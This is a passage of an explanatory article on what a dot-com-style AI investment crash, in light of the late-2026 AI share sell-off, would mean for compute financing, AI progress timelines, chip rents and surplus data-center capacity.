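# What a dot-com style AI crash would mean for AI progress, timelines and safety

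## The dot-com and telecom bust, and the AI sell-off of 2026

An AI crash, or AI bust, is a lasting fall in investment in artificial intelligence. Developing AI has become very expensive because frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), need fast-growing amounts of computing power, or compute. This compute comes from data centers full of specialized chips, and AI companies depend on investors and lenders to pay for many of them before the revenue arrives.

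If that money dries up, AI progress might slow down, but this is open to argument. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, published well before the sell-off of 2026, concluded that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), because almost no forecast of its arrival allows for a drop in spending. It also raised the possibility that companies rich enough to survive could buy up compute very cheaply and speed up their own research. The effect on safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is also uncertain. A slowdown could give researchers and governments more time to prepare, but a shortage of money could drain safety budgets or push struggling companies to cut corners.

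Most arguments about an AI crash start from the bust that ended the 1990s internet boom, and people can easily misremember where the money went.

### Dot-coms and fiber

The companies people remember from the bust are dot-coms such as Pets.com and the online grocer Webvan. Investors valued them at enormous sums, but the companies built little, so there was not much construction to stop when their shares collapsed. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T Labs during the boom, told Transformer that they put up some warehouses, but nothing on the scale of today's AI data centers.

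Telecom companies, by contrast, spent heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for the traffic they expected. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, by Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond economists Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), dates the boom from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation. Those changes made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain, and the forecasts proved badly wrong. Charles Gerena wrote in an article for the same bank that companies dug so many trenches in the streets of Washington, D.C., each burying cable beside what a rival had laid a month earlier, that Mayor Anthony Williams imposed a moratorium.

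The most damaging forecast concerned internet traffic. Executives, officials and investors repeated that traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing eight to sixteen times a year. James Crowe, head of the fiber company Level 3, cited the figure to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fiber could not keep up with demand. Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth*, a paper from the end of the boom, that traffic had grown that fast only for a short time in 1995 and 1996. From early 1997 it was doubling about once a year.

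Anyone could have caught the mistake with arithmetic. At the end of 1994, the US internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had then grown sixteenfold every year for six years, it would have increased by a factor of almost 17 million. Divided among 500 million users, a generous count for the time, that traffic would have come to about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most people in 2000 connected through modems that managed at most 28,000 bits per second, typically for less than an hour a day.

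Errors in growth rates compound. A builder who expected traffic to grow tenfold a year would have planned for 10,000 times the original traffic after four years, while annual doubling gives 16 times. Extra capacity did not quickly create its own demand either. Odlyzko found that on the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, capacity grew 165% a year between May 1996 and February 2001 while traffic grew 88%. Tripling the link's capacity in late 1998 set off only a brief spurt in traffic growth.

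Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traced the number to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which credited the backbone company UUNET with an estimate that traffic doubled every 100 days. In the same exchange, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. People had taken the growth of one company's network as evidence of how fast the whole industry needed to build.

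In the dot-com bust, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value, according to Transformer. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest US bankruptcy up to then. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, as Croucher points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), but many of the companies that had built them were gone.

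The AI boom resembles the telecom boom more than the dot-com boom, since so much of the money goes into physical assets that companies buy ahead of demand. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that, through 2030, the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The parallel is imperfect because telecom builders relied on a claim about existing traffic that the available data already contradicted, while the disagreement over AI is about future revenue. Gartner's pessimistic figure is also a forecast, and a data center that opens in 2029 will have had little time to earn anything by 2030.

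### Three meanings of "crash"

People use "crash" to mean that share prices fall, that companies invest less, or that AI systems stop getting much better. Any of these can happen without the others. Here, "sell-off" means a fall in share prices alone, while "crash" and "bust" mean a lasting fall in investment.

Stocks fell sharply in April 2025 after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, but no bust followed. Eighteen months later the Nasdaq set a record, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was selling more than twice as much as a year before.

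Investment can also fall while investors remain keen, because local opposition can block a fully funded data center. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Lower spending might even support some share prices. Croucher quotes Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, arguing that a slowdown could free up cash at the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that own most large data centers.

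A stall in what AI can do is also distinct from a fall in investment. Telecom investment collapsed after 2000, but the internet kept spreading and improving. Researchers could also run short of ideas while the money keeps coming. MacCarthy and Klaus think something close to this is under way, with labs spending astronomical sums on ever smaller improvements. Their evidence is that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools, and that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. But this evidence is about what customers will pay for, and a model can improve a great deal in ways a typical office doesn't need.

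### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite reached its record close on October 6, 2026. Trouble appeared first among the "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent out access to them. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest, fell 17% in mid-October.

On November 3 the Democrats won the US midterm elections by a wide margin, after campaigns that featured heavy opposition to data centers. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to voters' support for limits on data centers. The drop left the index nearly 12% below its record, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026). The chipmaker AMD fell 17% and Nvidia 9%.

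Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on November 12 over a personal scandal that involved a suspected Chinese asset. The Nasdaq lost 10% in the following week. The worst day was Friday, November 20, when the index fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, about 18% below its record. Nvidia fell 14% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the chipmaker's accounting. By then Nvidia's shares had lost more than 40% since early October.

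Anthropic went public that week, having already lowered its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On November 19 it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and for a while valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and fell to around $89 the next day, still above the offer price at the end of the market's worst week.

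Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, and by November 27 the Nasdaq had rebounded to 24,129.50, though Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) noted that it was still heading for its worst November since 2008. On December 4 the index fell 2.37%, to 24,186.78. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter.

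At that close, the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record. It was still up about 4% for the year, based on the year-to-date figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

### Why shares fell

President Trump blamed the November 5 drop on the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus call that a rewriting of history, since AI shares had fallen sharply before anyone voted. They think investors had recognized that AI revenue was unlikely to match AI spending. The index figures partly support their account. If the Nasdaq was nearly 12% below its record after falling 5.5% that day, it had already lost about 7% before then, though some of that loss may have come on November 4, which was also after the vote.

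Chipmakers and neoclouds led the losses on November 5, but that does not settle whether investors feared that voters would stop data center construction or thought there was too much of it. These companies earn their money from the construction, so they would lose in either case.

High interest rates may also have contributed to the sell-off. The Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds was around 5%. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive. They also lower the present value of distant profits, which make up much of what investors pay for in an AI company. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 82 cents today at an interest rate of 2% and about 61 cents at 5%. Croucher attributes much of the sell-off to rates and interprets it as a judgment on how companies finance AI rather than on the technology. But rates don't explain the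 worst days well, because AI shares sank on November 20 and December 4 even though bond yields fell on both days. On December 4, more companies in the S&P 500 index rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). High rates may have left AI shares vulnerable, but something else triggered the falls on those days.

Nvidia's troubles clearly moved the market, which rallied when Huang returned. But they cannot explain the mid-October slide in neoclouds, which came a month before Huang resigned. The tech analyst Dan Ives blamed a "perfect storm" of the elections, the data center backlash, Huang's exit and the Federal Reserve. He also called the selling a panic and advised investors not to join it.

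Doubt about revenue is the best-supported explanation for the sell-off, because it predated the election and was still moving prices a month afterward. The clearest case is SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI. Its shares were up 15% in Tokyo on December 4 when the report of OpenAI's missed target came out, and the news helped turn that gain into a 7% loss by the close, according to the Associated Press. Nvidia also had bad news that day, including an expected delay to its quarterly report, so the American losses are harder to attribute to a single cause.

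So far only share prices have fallen. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in mid-November, more than double the figure of a year earlier, and investors gave Anthropic a record sum during the worst week of the sell-off. These signs partly reflect earlier conditions, since Nvidia's quarter ended before the heaviest selling, and there are hints that financing is tightening. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default hit a record on November 5, and Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing its own customers. A lasting drop in investment would take months to show up in the figures. Models kept improving through the autumn, but investors worried about whether customers would pay enough for them.

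## How much a fall in investment would slow AI progress

Investment speeds up AI progress mainly by buying compute, so how much a fall in investment would slow progress depends on how labs pay for their chips and how much each extra chip improves their models.

### How labs pay for compute

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, though its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. It could not pay for this out of profits, so other companies borrowed the money against Anthropic's promise to rent what they bought and built. Epoch AI's case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

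About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, then buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom must then cover what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

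The guarantee applies to $30 billion of the loans. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Only part of that gap is due to the guarantee, because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid last.

Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the loans for one site, Lake Mariner, carry 7.75% interest.

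Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Investors had arranged much of the debt before the sharp growth in Anthropic's revenue, which passed $47 billion a year by May 2026. But that conclusion depends on the labs continuing to grow, and the guarantees offer less protection in an industry-wide bust than in the failure of a single lab. If demand for AI fell enough that Anthropic could not pay its rent, used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be suffering too. Google is a more reliable guarantor because it has advertising income.

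### Lending and spending since September 2026

Spending was still rising fast when the sell-off began. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they invested in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In mid-October the research firm TrendForce put the 2026 spending of nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion, up 106% in a year, and forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce therefore already expected growth to slow by almost half, to a little under 60%.

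More of this money now comes from lenders. In January, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves the world's central banks, forecast that AI companies' investment would outgrow the cash their businesses generate. By November, the European Central Bank (ECB) had counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the big tech companies' books, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI companies also finance and buy from one another, and the ECB warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that these circular deals make real demand hard to gauge.

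Borrowing has become more expensive, but lenders have not withdrawn. ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote to members of the European Parliament on November 6 that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros, and that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. Torsten Slok (2026), Apollo's chief economist, argues that this boom has steadier backers than earlier ones because pension funds and insurers supply much of the money. Apollo led the loans for Anthropic's chips, so it has a stake in that argument. Pension funds and insurers are less likely than bank depositors to demand their money back in a panic, but they can still decline to lend again, and fast growth in compute needs new loans every year.

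Conditions have worsened most for the neoclouds. In early December the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of their capital spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), a Chinese news report. The firm now expects their spending growth to slow from about 40% in 2027 to high single digits in 2028. It also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%.

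Money is only part of the problem. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts blamed slow permits and late construction as well as costlier debt and a weak market for risky corporate bonds. Microsoft had already lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because its neocloud partners were behind schedule, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Demand was strong in November, when chip-rental companies said customers were lined up for years (Thoelcke, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, 2026). CoreWeave could also still raise money. CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion in it just as the lower forecasts came out.

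Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for the strongest labs. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than all the debt in the case study. The conclusion looks doubtful for companies with weaker credit. Lenders are counting on growth, but OpenAI's revenue is flat. The cut to the neocloud forecast averages about $130 billion a year, less than a tenth of what TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend in 2027. Forecasters therefore expect investment to grow more slowly rather than fall, but slower growth can still delay AI.

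### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much a slowdown in compute would slow progress in capability. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, the evaluation group where Becker works, devised the measure and found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

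The model has two equations, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that a lab uses to train a model, and A is the quality of its algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, and F is whatever function turns the two into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that the lab spends on experiments, λ reflects how much it helps to run more experiments, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

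If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate, the pace at which extra experiments just offset new ideas becoming harder to find. More compute therefore helps both by allowing bigger training runs and by improving algorithms. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at constant rates, the paper infers that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizons, so each doubling of time horizons would take twice as long.

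This works only if every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor when algorithms are held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. They estimated the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

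A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. At that slope, ten times the compute gives nearly three times the time horizon. But two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off at the top of the range. If the leveling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks would be seven years instead of two.

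In the model, if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending plans imply, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. This scenario is a planned slowdown with no crash or recovery. A permanent slowdown delays each later milestone by more, while the delay from a bust stops growing once compute growth recovers.

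### How long a delay would be

By the same proportionality, if a temporary bust cuts compute growth to a fraction r of its old rate for T years, a lab makes only rT years' worth of its usual progress in that time. Once growth recovers, every later milestone arrives (1−r)T years late. For example, halving growth for two years delays later milestones by one year.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Two more years at that pace would multiply time horizons by about 100, to some 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. If compute growth were halved, time horizons would double every 7.2 months and reach about 270 hours in two years, instead of in one year at the current pace.

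The delay is one year whatever the doubling time, but a year's delay sets models back further when progress is fast. At the new pace, it leaves time horizons a tenth as long as they would have been, compared with a little less than a third at the old seven-month pace. If the new pace continued, models would reach one-month tasks in the second half of 2027, well before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues projected in their 2025 paper assuming no slowdown.

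The rule is about growth in compute, not spending. Chips that a lab bought last year keep working, so its compute can grow even while its spending falls. But fast growth requires bigger purchases every year, so it slows as soon as purchases level off. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The table below shows what would happen if a lab growing at that rate changed its purchases for two years, ignoring better chips and the retirement of old ones.

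| New purchases for two years | Growth in total compute | Delay if the old growth rate then returns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising as before | 4.8-fold | None |
| Stay at the previous year's level | 2.1-fold | 1.1 years |
| Fall to half that level | 1.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Stop | None | 2 years |

Two years of flat purchases would delay AI by about a year. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts growth in the high single digits for the neoclouds in 2028, which is close to flat. Better chips would shorten the delay, since the same budget would buy more compute each year.

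However, the last column assumes a very strong recovery. To regain its old growth rate after a two-year freeze, the lab would have to buy more than four times as much as it had the year before. If its purchases only resumed growing at their former pace, the delay would gradually lengthen to two years.

### Why the effect would come late and fade slowly

A cut in investment would take time to affect AI labs. Under a post about a possible crash in AI stocks, a reader argued that a bust would slow AI more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponentially growing investment. The writer Benjamin Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. He said cuts might start to matter only after a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral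 of falling investment and slowing progress was less likely.

Anthropic's loans illustrate the lag. The lenders release money for the TPUs in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A fall in share prices does not cancel those deliveries. Labs could also protect their largest training runs for a while by taking compute from experiments, though in Whitfill and colleagues' model algorithms would then improve more slowly.

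Long construction times would then slow a recovery. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A lab can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a very large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. If chipmakers canceled factories during a bust, labs could not immediately buy four times as many chips when investment returned. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years.

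Long lead times would slow growth even without a crash. Epoch AI calculated that these lead times delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Some of the delay that people might blame on a crash would therefore have happened anyway.

### AI that does AI research

The proportional rule assumes that compute is the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. In that version, if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could weaken the link between compute and progress much more. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would fail in a "software-only singularity", a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI without needing more chips.

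There are signs that AI already uses research compute better than people do. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

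Doubling every three months means a 16-fold gain in a year, far more than the 2.2-fold growth in OpenAI's compute. If even a fraction of that gain carried over to the labs' own work, a freeze on buying chips would delay progress much less than the table suggests. But choosing experiments for eight tasks is a small part of research, and some ideas can be shown to work only in large training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage of compute would limit them too.

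The recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. Time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025, so on that assumption compute should also be growing about twice as fast. Spending has sped up, which may explain part of the change. METR also used new, harder tasks, so the old and new doubling times are not fully comparable.

### What forecasters expect

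Todd wrote in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might push back the arrival of transformative AI by a couple of years. Under the proportional rule, a two-year delay would require compute growth to stop for two years or halve for four, either of which would be a severe bust. But Todd also thought a crash might reveal lower expectations for AI, so part of the estimate may reflect those expectations rather than a delay caused by the crash.

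In *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) put the chance of a 20% fall in the Nasdaq lasting six months at about 25% within the next few years, and thought such a fall would usually slow progress only slightly. One reader questioned how a crisis could have "at most modest effects" on timelines that rely on labs raising huge sums for data centers, and added that frightened investors might cut back further than made economic sense. Another reader answered that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

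The disagreement is largely about whether a fall in share prices would reduce investment. Todd originally thought share prices could easily fall without investment falling, since hyperscalers have steady revenue from other businesses. Todd now considers this less likely, because companies are borrowing more of the money they invest and their spending is far higher relative to their revenue.

Even a real bust might not delay AI progress by many years. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimated that a bust could leave the compute used for models in 2031 at as little as a third of an optimistic projection of 200-fold to 400-fold growth. If growth on that scale takes five or six years, a threefold shortfall would mean a delay of about one year. This is an informal guess, but it agrees with the delay from a two-year freeze.

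### A cause of delay or a sign of weak AI

A crash could also change forecasts without slowing progress, by revealing that AI was less promising than investors had believed. A participant in *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguished between money as something AI development needs and money as a sign of how well it is going. Losing funding would lengthen timelines even for someone who thought the technology was about to succeed. A market fall in itself is a weaker reason to lengthen them, because markets can fall for reasons unrelated to AI models, such as trouble in Taiwan's chip industry. The participant trusted direct information about what models can do more than market prices, and added that anyone who lengthens their timelines after a collapse should have shortened them during the boom.

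The person who started the discussion gave the indicator more weight. In their view, investors are betting on productivity gains that language models will not deliver, because each tenfold increase in compute brings smaller benefits and is harder to pay for. A bust would then reflect a technical problem that cheaper loans would not solve.

The sell-off of 2026 does not fit that account well. A reader discussing Mowshowitz's post had predicted that the bubble would burst once time horizons returned to doubling every seven months. Instead, shares fell while METR was measuring a doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI's missed revenue target supports the pessimists better, since customers would presumably pay more for AI that transformed their work. But a lab can lose revenue to competitors while the technology improves. The ECB named cheaper AI models as one threat to AI companies' valuations,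 according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

If this sell-off grew into a bust, that would therefore be a reason to expect delays in AI progress, but only weak evidence that AI had stopped improving. A stall in time horizons while compute was still growing would be stronger evidence, because a shortage of money could not explain it.

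## Whether a bust would leave cheap compute, and who would use it

A lab that lost half its funding would not necessarily lose half its compute, because a bust would also lower the price of compute. The telecom bust made bandwidth cheap for years. An AI bust could similarly make compute cheap for AI research, but only if the data centers stay useful long enough and labs can get access to them.

### What happened to the fiber

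In June 2001, the Deseret News reported that 95% of fiber-optic lines were idle. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* puts the idle share of long-distance fiber at about 97.5% in 2002. The Deseret News also cited a Morgan Stanley Dean Witter estimate that bandwidth prices could fall 60% in 2001, after a similar fall in 2000. Two such falls would leave prices at 16% of their original level. IDT, an international phone company, reported a similar drop, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million, for a ten-year contract on a line carrying nearly 600 conversations.

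Companies laid some of the spare fiber deliberately, because extra cable costs little once a trench is open. Level 3 buried 12 conduits along its routes and left several empty for later. Phone companies objected to counting "dark" fiber, which has no equipment attached to send light through it, as part of the supply. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold, and better equipment raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

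Level 3 survived the bust and bought failed competitors' networks. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) reports that by April 2006, when Level 3 bought ICG's fiber, carriers were lighting more of the dark fiber and there was talk of new cable across the Pacific. That five-year wait is about what one would expect, since filling a network that is 95% idle requires 20-fold growth in demand, which takes a little over four years if demand doubles annually.

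Bandwidth was cheap when YouTube launched in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007. But companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, according to Communications of the ACM. The bust made the existing network cheap and held back its expansion. That suited websites better than it would suit AI labs that need several times more compute every year.

### Which parts of a data center would last

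Much of the cost of a fiber network goes into digging trenches and laying ducts. The ducts last for decades, and companies can cheaply replace the fiber inside them. In an AI data center, by contrast, most of the money goes into chips, which age faster than the rest of the facility. For example, about 70% of the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout pays for chips.

People often estimate that AI chips stay useful for three to five years. Mihir Kshirsagar, director of Princeton University's Technology Policy Clinic, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down* that their life is this short because newer chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive and typical AI work wears chips out. If demand for compute took as long to recover as demand for bandwidth did after the dot-com crash, many of the chips would be obsolete before anyone needed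 them.

But a chip's useful life also depends on how scarce chips are. Although Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, the price of renting one on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

A bust would reverse that, but owners would have good reason to keep their chips running even at very low rents. OpenAI's data centers use about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 11 cents an hour, about 5% of the March rent. Staff and maintenance add to that, but rents could still fall a long way before it made sense to switch the chips off.

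The buildings, power connections and permits should outlast several generations of chips, and they may also be getting harder to obtain. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centers and that companies canceled $260 billion of projects in 2026. A finished site with power is the closest thing in AI to an empty fiber duct, because its buyer would save years of construction but would still have to pay for new chips, the largest part of the cost.

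### Whether the data centers have other uses

Shane Greenstein, a professor at Harvard Business School, doubts that stranded AI data centers would be worth much. They run on GPUs, which are excellent at math but inefficient at general computing. Greenstein told Transformer that the sites are poorly suited to storage or backup, and that developers often build them far from most users, where land and power are cheap. A Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories now houses a data center, but Greenstein finds it much harder to imagine a second use for a data center in the middle of Louisiana. Another expert suggested that stranded data centers could be used to mine cryptocurrency.

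Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development at University College London, compares AI data centers to "very expensive steel plants" and does not consider them infrastructure. They make a product, and the existing internet delivers it. Canals, railways and the telegraph, by contrast, gave businesses access to new markets, so even an overbuilt network was useful to the whole economy.

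These are good reasons to doubt that an AI bust would benefit the wider economy the way cheap fiber did. They matter less for AI progress, because AI labs want exactly what these plants produce. Similarly, another steelmaker might be glad to have a bankrupt steel plant, even though it would be useless as a railway.

Distance from users is not much of an obstacle for AI either, except for live translation and voice conversations. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start answering. Greenstein also expects data centers designed for training to be less efficient at running finished models for users. But customers were not selective in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found that every type of GPU available on demand had sold out.

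In October 2026 MacCarthy still described a shortage, citing a Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would need 86 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028 but that only 68 would come online. But MacCarthy expects a glut to follow, as one did with railways and fiber.

### Chip rents since November 2026

Rents began to fall within weeks. The table shows rental prices for three Nvidia chips. The prices come from Ornn, a company that tracks actual rental deals, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news report. The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

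| Chip | Peak | Hourly rent in late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |

SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI, cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Small customers now pay roughly what Anthropic and Google do, so most of the premium they paid for scarce chips is gone. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups are quietly trying to offload capacity.

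This is still far from a telecom-style glut. The H200 is an improved H100, and its rent in late November was nearly three times the H100's contract price in March. Short-term and one-year prices are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests rents remain high. Weak demand may not be the only cause of the decline. SpaceX plans to install many of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027, which gives it a reason to rent out its current ones quickly.

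For frontier labs, the kind of compute matters as well as the price. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents are falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters are becoming more expensive. Musk is selling this compute, so his claim warrants some caution. If he is right, the early surplus is mostly in small, separate deployments, which are useful for small experiments and for running models but less so for the largest training runs.

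Anthropic's choices also suggest that frontier labs care most about new chips. Anthropic does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to a SemiAnalysis briefing covered by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). SpaceX is already offering the chips to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price.

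### How surplus compute would reach the labs

The frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open models and other uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see. By then, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running total.

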